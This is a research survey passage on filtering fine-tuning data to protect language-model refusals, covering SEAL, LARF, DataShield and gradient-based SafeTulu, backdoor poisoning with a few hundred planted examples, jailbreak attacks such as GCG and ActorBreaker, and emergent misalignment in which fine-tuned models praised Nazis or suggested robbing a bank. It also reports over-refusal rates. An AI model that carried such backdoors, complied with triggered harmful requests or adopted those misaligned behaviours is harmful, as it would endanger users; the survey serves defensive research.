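Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, define a bad example by its effect on training. SEAL gives each training example a weight, then adjusts the weights so that a model trained on the weighted data does well on a separate set of trusted, safe answers:

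$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_w) \quad\text{where } \theta_w \text{ minimises } \sum_{i} w_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on training example $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, $w_i$ is that example's weight, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the average loss on the safe set. The second expression is ordinary fine-tuning on the weighted data, and the first selects the weights so that the fine-tuned model predicts the safe answers well.

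Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the example weights, so SEAL updates the model and the example weights together in small steps. The full version trains two copies of the model, one on the safe set and the weighted data, the other on the weighted data alone. If an example's loss is higher under the first copy than under the second, learning the safe answers has made that example harder to fit, and SEAL lowers its weight.

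Most of the experiments used only the first copy, which takes less compute. In this version, a high loss alone is enough to lower an example's weight, so safe examples that are difficult or unfamiliar might lose weight too.

Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary examples from a dataset called SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, then kept the 80% that SEAL ranked highest. They also tried adding a small number of safe responses to harmful requests. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full mixture, so 50% means no difference. These are the win rates on a set of harmful requests:

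| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Merlinite 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| SEAL's 80% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Full mixture plus 2–3% safe examples | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| SEAL's 80% plus safe examples | 77.3% | 64.9% |

SEAL clearly beat random selection, but two features of the experiment made filtering easier. First, the trusted safe set was 112,000 other examples from SlimOrca, the source of all the ordinary training examples. SEAL could therefore have succeeded by recognising SlimOrca's style rather than harm. Second, unsafe examples made up 19.6% of the mixture, and SEAL removed 20%. A developer with scraped data would not know what share to remove. GradShield, one of several later filters listed in *Antibody* (2026), adapts its threshold to the data instead of removing a fixed share.

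SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data. Merlinite's average win rate on safety tests rose by about 14 points with SEAL's selections and by 15 points with a random selection. The random 20% presumably contained the same proportion of unsafe examples as the full mixture, but the model trained on far fewer of them.

We cannot compare SEAL's win rates directly with SAFT's results, because a win rate shows only which answer GPT-4 preferred, and the preferred answer to a harmful request may still be harmful. SAFT needs 100 labelled examples and one pass through the data, while SEAL needs a large trusted set and its own training run. Training SEAL's selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full mixture, but the same selection can be reused for later models.

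SEAL helped much less when the data had no planted harmful examples. Its average win rate over three tests was only 1.5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, and random selection's was 0.8 points higher. *DataShield* (2026) retested SEAL on ordinary samples from Alpaca and Dolly, removing 20% of each, and found that two filters based on internal representations preserved refusals better than SEAL did.

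### How many harmful examples survive

A filter's recall is the share of harmful examples that it catches. If a dataset has $N$ examples, a share $c$ of them is harmful and the filter has recall $r$, the number of harmful examples left is

$$N \times c \times (1 - r)$$

For a million examples, the recall figures for SAFT and for the weakest and strongest of the 2025 classifiers give:

| Harmful share before filtering | Left at 59% recall | Left at 91% recall | Left at 95% recall |
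|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 410 | 90 | 50 |
| 1% | 4,100 | 900 | 500 |
| 5% | 20,500 | 4,500 | 2,500 |

False alarms also matter more when harmful examples are rare. SAFT flagged about 22% of the harmless examples in its test with 30% contamination. At the same error rates, it would remove about 213,000 harmless examples and 5,900 harmful ones from a million examples with 1% contamination. The developer could raise the threshold, but more harmful examples would remain in the data.

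The hundreds of harmful examples that survive filtering outnumber the few that Qi and colleagues needed, but whether they matter depends on whether ordinary data dilutes their effect. For one kind of deliberate attack, ordinary data hardly dilutes it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, in which planted examples teach a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears.

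Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training text to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues summarised the results with an equation for the ASR, given $\beta$ planted examples in a set of $n$:

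$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

| Planted examples | ASR, 1,000 examples in total | ASR, 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

With 30 planted examples, making the dataset 100 times as large lowers the attack success rate by only about four points. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

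If the relationship held for a million examples, ten times more than they tested, small differences in recall would matter a lot. Suppose an attacker plants 200 examples. A filter with 59% recall leaves 82 of them, and the equation gives an ASR of 86%. With 91% recall, 18 remain and the ASR is about 34%. With 95% recall, 10 remain and it is about 4%. A good filter could therefore stop such an attack, provided its recall is as high on planted examples as on openly harmful ones. That is doubtful, because an attacker can rewrite examples to get past the filter, as in the Virus attack that *Antibody* describes.

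Unlike planted examples, harmful conversations included by accident in a scraped log cover many subjects and share no trigger, so they do not all teach the same narrow response. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, though each training set also contained one refusal for every planted example. Their result does not mean that 500 ordinary harmful examples in a million would undo a model's refusals.

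The results from Choi and colleagues' unfiltered models are more relevant. When the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from 10% to 30%, the rate of harmful responses rose only from 35.2% to 40.9%. Most of the damage may therefore come from the first few per cent of harmful examples, but Choi and colleagues tested no shares between zero and 10%, where many scraped datasets probably lie.

### Adding safe examples

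A developer can also add examples in which the model refuses harmful requests, instead of searching for harmful examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Most of the added responses were refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a few hundred, or about 3% of the training set, substantially reduced harmful responses.

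Adding safe examples also made the models refuse too often. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safe examples in the training data, the model gave an overcautious response to more than half of the prompts. This problem did not show up on standard benchmarks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without the safe examples and 77.1% with all 2,000.

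If a few well-chosen examples work as well as many, a developer might avoid some of this cost. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea with Llama 2 7B and the same kind of data. Not all of Bianchi and colleagues' safe examples are refusals of harmful requests. Some are harmless answers, and a few refuse a harmless request. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to pick out the refusals of harmful requests, then drew equally from each category of harm. They compared this method, which they call behaviour-aware sampling, with random choice:

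| Safe examples added to 20,000 | ASR, random choice | ASR, behaviour-aware choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 58% | About 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

On a second test, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, adding 150 examples lowered the average from 2.37 to 1.48 with random selection and to 1.19 with behaviour-aware selection. By 500 examples, the two methods performed almost equally well. As Pham and colleagues added more examples, excess refusal rose and each increase improved safety less. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered the ASR by less than two points.

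The other training data in these experiments was ordinary Alpaca text. Qi and colleagues tested whether safe examples can also counteract openly harmful ones. When they added 100 safe examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%. A filter that caught nearly all the harmful examples would remove the cause, whereas adding refusals only counteracts it.

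Shen and colleagues' comparison suggests that developers should both filter their data and add safe examples. The combination had the highest win rate for both Merlinite and Llama 3. Adding safe examples without filtering worked slightly better than SEAL alone for Merlinite and somewhat worse for Llama 3. The win rates don't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so the comparison could have missed an increase in those refusals.

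Safe examples can also hide damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 safe examples, all refusals, that did not. The model gave harmful responses to only 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, but to 63.3% of those with it. A developer who tested the model only without the trigger would have concluded that the safe examples had worked.

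## Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

Removing every openly harmful example would not fully protect a model's refusals, because ordinary training data can weaken them too. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned two chat models on each set for one epoch and measured the share of 330 harmful requests that received a response with the worst harmfulness rating:

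| Model | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The damage was much less than 100 openly harmful examples caused, but it can happen to a developer whose data looks entirely ordinary. In every case, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got past the refusals more often than other requests did.

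Lower learning rates and larger batches generally reduced the damage. Mixing in safe examples also helped, but only partly. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### A small subset can do much of the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, traced much of the problem to a small part of each dataset. They first used keywords to delete examples with harmful content. From the rest they picked the 100 examples that most resembled known harmful ones, judged either by the model's internal representations or by gradients (the changes that training on an example would make to the model). They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on those 100 examples alone and sent it 520 harmful requests:

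| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by internal representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full set | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on the worst 100 examples in Alpaca did about as much damage as training on 100 openly harmful examples, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%.

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. To check whether these formats mattered, He and colleagues trained on 100 random examples of each. The ASR was 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for mathematics. They also took the 100 random examples behind the 13.0% figure and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the ASR to 55.5%, although the content had hardly changed. He and colleagues suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words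 of a response. A model that has learned to begin with "1. The first step is" may no longer begin with "I'm sorry".

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most come from Llama 2 models, and He and colleagues never removed the suspect examples from the full set to test whether the rest was safe. The full-set runs also used one epoch and large batches, while the small-set runs used five epochs and small batches, so the 71.0% and 34.6% are not directly comparable.

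### Why a content filter misses these examples

Fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's refusals even when they pass a content filter. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such conversations as a deliberate attack. In them, the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless tasks, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. After ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 87.3%.

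The June 2026 paper *DataShield*, one of two that summer to give that name to different filters, offers an explanation. It examined Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. After training, the model's internal representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted in the direction associated with compliance. If harmless examples weaken refusals by making the model more compliant in general, a score for how harmful the text is will measure the wrong thing.

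The same paper tested this with Llama Guard 3, a specialised safety classifier. The classifier ranked the Dolly examples by how likely they were to be unsafe, and the researchers trained models on 1,000 examples from either end of the ranking. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often comply with them:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 rated most unsafe | 1,000 rated safest |
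|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 37.0% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 21.5% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 26.8% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

The classifier found some damaging examples, but the examples it rated safest did more damage than random ones, and for Llama 3.1 they did more damage than those it rated most unsafe. The comparison with random examples is uncertain, because a very similar experiment in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) got an ASR of 50 to 55% from random Dolly examples. Compared with that result, the "safest" examples were roughly as damaging as random ones for two of the models and more damaging for the third. Under either comparison, a good rating from the classifier did not indicate that an example was safe to train on.

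### Scoring examples by internal representations

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF) checks whether the model represents an example more like compliance with a harmful request or more like a refusal, regardless of the example's topic. SAFT finds its scoring direction in the training data, so that data must include a fair number of harmful examples. LARF instead compares each example with outside reference examples, so it can work on data that contains nothing openly harmful.

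Li and colleagues first find the layer of the model that matters most for refusals. They strengthen or weaken one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, then count how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts (such as how to "kill time") the model refuses. In Llama 3 8B, changing the 13th layer had the largest effect.

They then take 100 harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and record the model's representation of every pair at that layer. Averaging the two groups gives a safe reference $r_{\text{safe}}$ and an unsafe reference $r_{\text{unsafe}}$. A training example with representation $r$ gets the score

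$$\text{score}(r) = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where the cosine is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. An example with a cosine of 0.60 to the unsafe reference and 0.45 to the safe one scores 0.15, so LARF would remove it before an example with the two figures reversed, which scores −0.15. Subtracting the second cosine matters, because the ranking was worse when Li and colleagues used the unsafe reference alone.

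Like He and colleagues, they first trained models on the extremes of the ranking. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on DirectHarm4, where the original model had an ASR of 13.3%:

| Dataset | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 highest-scoring | 1,000 lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 22.5% | 49.5% | 0.3% |
| Dolly | 54.0% | 84.0% | 3.8% |

Training on the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Length may be part of the reason, since short replies have little room for harmful detail. The lowest-scoring Dolly answers averaged 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 75 for the whole set and 269 for the highest-scoring answers. The Alpaca ranking also supports He and colleagues' observation about lists, since 872 of the 1,000 highest-scoring answers were in list form, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000.

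A developer would not train on the extremes, though. The practical test is to remove the highest-scoring examples and train on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with three specialised datasets: Magicoder (programming), PubMedQA (medical research) and MetaMath (mathematics). From 10,000 examples of each, they removed 2,000 either at random or by LARF score. The table gives the ASR after random removal, then after LARF:

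| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| PubMedQA | 29.3% → 28.8% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 25.8% → 20.5% |
| MetaMath | 18.8% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

LARF was never worse than random removal, and scores on the three subjects barely changed. But the average ASR fell only from 22.8% to 20.1%, and most of that drop came from the programming data. Among larger models tested on PubMedQA, LARF's advantage over random removal was 6 points for Qwen2.5 72B but less than one point for Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B. Even a ranking that separates the best and worst examples very well can make a weak filter, because the thousands of examples in the middle also do damage.

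### Larger gains on general instruction data

The July *DataShield* found much larger gains on Alpaca and Dolly. Its filter resembles LARF, with two changes. It uses three models to score the data instead of one, and it describes safe and unsafe answers by 16 directions each instead of a single average. If $h_k$ is model $k$'s representation of an example, and $\phi(h_k, U)$ is the share of its squared length that lies along a set of directions $U$, the risk score is

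$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[\phi(h_k, U_k^{\text{unsafe}}) - \phi(h_k, U_k^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

If 30% of the squared length lies along the unsafe directions and 20% along the safe ones in all three models, the score is 0.10.

The researchers removed 20% of each dataset and fine-tuned four other models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. These are the average ASRs over the four models on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

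| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 49% | 56% |
| Random removal | 46% | 47% |
| He and colleagues' gradient method | 33% | 34% |
| LARF | 28% | 29% |
| DataShield | 18% | 18% |

All three filters clearly beat random removal, and DataShield had almost no effect on the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. LARF beat random removal by about 18 points here, but by less than 3 in Li and colleagues' own removal test. One likely reason is that Alpaca and Dolly are much more varied than a set of medical questions, so a filter has more to choose between. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller part of each model in that test, which probably caused less damage for a filter to prevent.

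The researchers also tried keeping every example but ignoring the riskiest passages during training. The attack success rate averaged 14.9% across all their tests, compared with 15.1% when they removed whole examples, so the two methods had almost the same effect on safety.

### Scoring examples by gradients

An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to each of the model's parameters. Suppose that the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$. Its loss on a different example $z'$ then falls by approximately

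$$\eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If $z'$ is an unsafe response and the dot product is positive, training on $z$ makes the unsafe response more likely, even if $z$ is about arithmetic.

He and colleagues scored each example by the product of its gradient with the average gradient of harmful answers, minus its product with the average gradient of refusals. The score picked out the more harmful examples only when it included this subtraction. Without it, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-scoring ones. With it, the lowest-scoring examples gave 3.8% and the highest-scoring gave 66.5%. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because these often show whether the model is refusing and gave more informative gradients.

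Calculating and storing a full gradient for every example is impractical for a large dataset. To cover the whole Tulu 3 mixture, Reddy and colleagues used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They compressed each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, then approximated that grid with two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. $u$ summarises how the layer's output would have to change, and $v$ summarises the inputs that reached the layer. Processing all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

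For comparison they used 43,469 unsafe responses from a public dataset called SafeRLHF, which they sorted into clusters with similar gradients. The similarity between a training example $x$ and a cluster $c$ is the average over the cluster's members $t$, summed over the layers $\ell$:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c}\sum_{\ell}\,(u_\ell^x \cdot u_\ell^t)\,(v_\ell^x \cdot v_\ell^t)$$

Suppose in one layer the two $v$ lists have a product of 0.8 and the two $u$ lists have a product of 0.5. The layer adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the score. If the $u$ product were −0.5, the layer would subtract 0.4, because the two examples would push the model in opposite directions. After adjusting the scores for the size of the gradients, Reddy and colleagues matched each example with its closest cluster and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to their matched clusters. They call the remaining 80% SafeTulu.

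### What SafeTulu achieved

Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with the full set and with three other sets that had 20% removed by different methods: random removal, a judge model that rated every example for safety, and He and colleagues' gradient method. They trained each model three times with different random seeds.

They then attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin with an agreeable answer. These are the average ASRs:

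| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for every model. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" for the three small models, which is relative. Qwen's ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reductions for Llama 3.2 and Olmo were 20% and 14%.

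A smaller training set does not explain these gains. Random removal did not help the three small models, and it seems to have made Qwen slightly worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, random removal accounted for 2.0 points of SafeTulu's 4.7-point gain. The remaining 2.7 points are encouraging but small for an average of three runs.

The other attack, ActorBreaker, spreads a harmful request over a conversation. It starts with innocent questions about related people or organisations and gradually steers the model towards the harmful goal. SafeTulu again did best:

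| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0% | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 43.7% | 37.7% |

Even after filtering, the models were still far from safe. GCG succeeded against the smaller models 30 to 41% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B resisted GCG well, but ActorBreaker succeeded against it in more than a third of cases. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how much the filter would help a much larger one.

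On ORBench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the four models refused an average of 62% after training on SafeTulu, 61% after random removal and 64% after training on the full set. These rates are all high, but they are similar, so SafeTulu did not lower the ASR simply by making the models refuse more.

The models also largely kept their capabilities, although the small models are a poor test of this because their scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro and MedQA, were not far above chance. Qwen appeared to gain nearly nine points on a test of following instructions, but random removal gave almost the same gain, and results with the full set varied widely between runs. Llama 3.1 8B is a better test. Compared with the full set, SafeTulu changed its scores by between −1.0 and +2.3 points on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. None of these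 tests measures how many false claims a model makes in a long answer, so the experiment does not show whether the filter affects hallucination.

### Was the judge model a fair comparison?

Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data that they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share removed | ASR, judge model | ASR, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
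| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge worked best at 10%, where it was only slightly behind the gradient filter. At 20% it was no better than no filter. The gap between the two methods is 8.7 points at 20%, but 4.7 points when each is compared at its best setting.

The judge probably scored too few examples above 0 to fill the 20% quota. It gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. At the 20% level, the filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of three mathematics sets, a coding set, a set of science tasks and a set of questions about tables. Reddy and colleagues take the nearly equal rates for mathematics as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of these examples scored 0 and a random draw filled the rest of the quota. If so, only about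 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and most of what the filter removed was a random sample. That would also explain why its results at 20% were close to those of random removal.

The gradient filter's benefit disappeared when Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data instead of 20%. A developer with a different dataset would need to train several models to find the right share to remove.

### What the gradient filter removed

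The gradient filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 19.4% of another mathematics set. Within NuminaMath, it was 1.7 times as likely as usual to remove examples that contained a failed attempt to run code, such as one that produced an error message because a software library was missing. In other sets, it disproportionately removed simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems whose answers track quantities through a story one step at a time. It tended to keep problems that used algebra or calculus.

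Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may teach a model to comply without hesitation. They call these patterns only suggestive because they found them by comparing the removed and kept examples after filtering. They did not test each pattern separately, for example by removing only the failed code runs and training a model on the rest. Error messages might therefore be harmless and merely common in examples that the filter removed for another reason.

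The patterns also don't match the earlier work well. Li and colleagues' riskiest examples were much longer than average, while the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the eleven main subsets. Mathematics was especially damaging in the study by He and colleagues, but the gradient filter kept more than 92% of NuminaMath. The studies used different models, data and scoring methods. No simple rule about lists, length or mathematics could replace the filters.

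The filter also removed about 40% of two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. For example, it removed a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography but kept a response that refused to help with a dogfight and suggested legal activities with dogs instead. The gradients of some refusals may resemble those of unsafe responses because both deal with the same harmful subject. SafeTulu lowered the ASR despite this loss, but a version that kept good refusals might do better.

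### How far this carries over to scraped data

Tulu 3 is a more realistic test than a dataset with planted harmful examples, because nobody added its damaging examples deliberately. The result also agrees with Rosser and Lee's tests on ordinary data, where filters beat random removal mainly on refusal. But Tulu 3 was carefully assembled, and scraped collections contain more openly harmful text, more duplicates and more formatting faults. No study here trained models on raw scraped data with and without such a filter.

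Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, the same eight processors would take about nine days to process the 198 million question-answer pairs in WebFAQ 2.0. Choosing what to compare the data with may be harder, since they tested only one set of unsafe responses and only general compliance with harmful requests. They did not test whether the method could reduce a particular fault, such as flattery.

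All six authors are affiliated with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that data selection works. They released SafeTulu and a tool for making versions with different amounts of data removed, so other researchers can check the results.

### A harder test with insecure code

Reddy and colleagues also tried their scores on insecure code, which contains no openly harmful text but can make a model trained on it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from each of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then scored every code example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers.

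Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model that supplied the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for Mistral after training is surprising because the code and the harmful answers look almost nothing alike. The result for Qwen is weak because the insecure example would score higher than the secure one in only about 60 of 100 random pairs. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher.

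For filtering, the figures from before training matter most, because a developer who wants to remove insecure code in advance does not yet have a model that the code has damaged. Those figures are close to chance or below it. The method could still help trace the cause after a model has gone wrong. To use it as a filter, the developer would have to train a model on the suspect data, score the examples with that model, and then train again from the start.

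## Wrong answers that cause broad misalignment

Researchers first discovered emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, a kind of data that gradient scores could barely pick out before training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to Python programming requests. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

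Training on secure code did not have this effect, so the flaws in the code caused it, not training on code in general. The effect was also smaller than the original rate of 20% misaligned answers suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this rate comes from eight questions that the experimenters picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

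When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o was also less truthful after training on insecure code. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was 75.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code.

### Bad advice has the same effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong answers can cause broad misalignment in fields other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and training it on the correct sets did not. When a user needed cash quickly, a model trained on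 wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may partly reflect the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the graders classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. In either case, a filter that caught only obvious errors would leave in subtle ones that do at least as much harm.

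To find a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of which are more likely than others to give wrong advice. Training on wrong advice then makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including their other habits.

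Researchers have since reported the effect for many other kinds of data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 published dataset files that reportedly cause it, on subjects from legal advice to sports and aesthetic preferences. But its test sets contain only bad answers, whereas a scraped collection mixes them with good ones.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code did so only at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. This increase might serve as an early warning, but it is not itself harmful behaviour.

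Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested more mixtures. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. Their conclusion warns that even 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. Their own results do not support this for safety. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that a judge model rated harmful:

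| Wrong share of training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

For code, the rate was 0% at every share. (The paper prints the finance figures twice, apparently in place of those for health.)

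The evidence that 10% wrong data damages performance is not much better. On 100 finance questions, GPT-4o gave 89 excellent answers before fine-tuning and only 16 after training with 10% obvious errors. But 83 of the fine-tuned model's other answers were good, and none was poor or dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 6,000 correct answers, so the drop from excellent to good might come from the style of the training answers and not from the errors. Serious damage appeared with more wrong data. The model trained with 50% wrong data gave 10 dangerous answers, and the model trained with 75% gave 51.

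The zeros in the table may also be too optimistic, because Ouyang and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer to each question, which can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. Epifano did misalign a model with a mixture that was half bad medical advice, but it was an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the other half of the data was general chat, not correct medical advice. Correct answers on the same subject might protect a model better because they directly contradict the bad ones, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of mixture on the same model.

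### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more reassuring conclusion. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, nearly all twice with different random seeds, and trained matching models on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned in both runs. Three others did in one run.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven, stopping there would have preserved at least 90% of what the model learned. OpenAI does not provide such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

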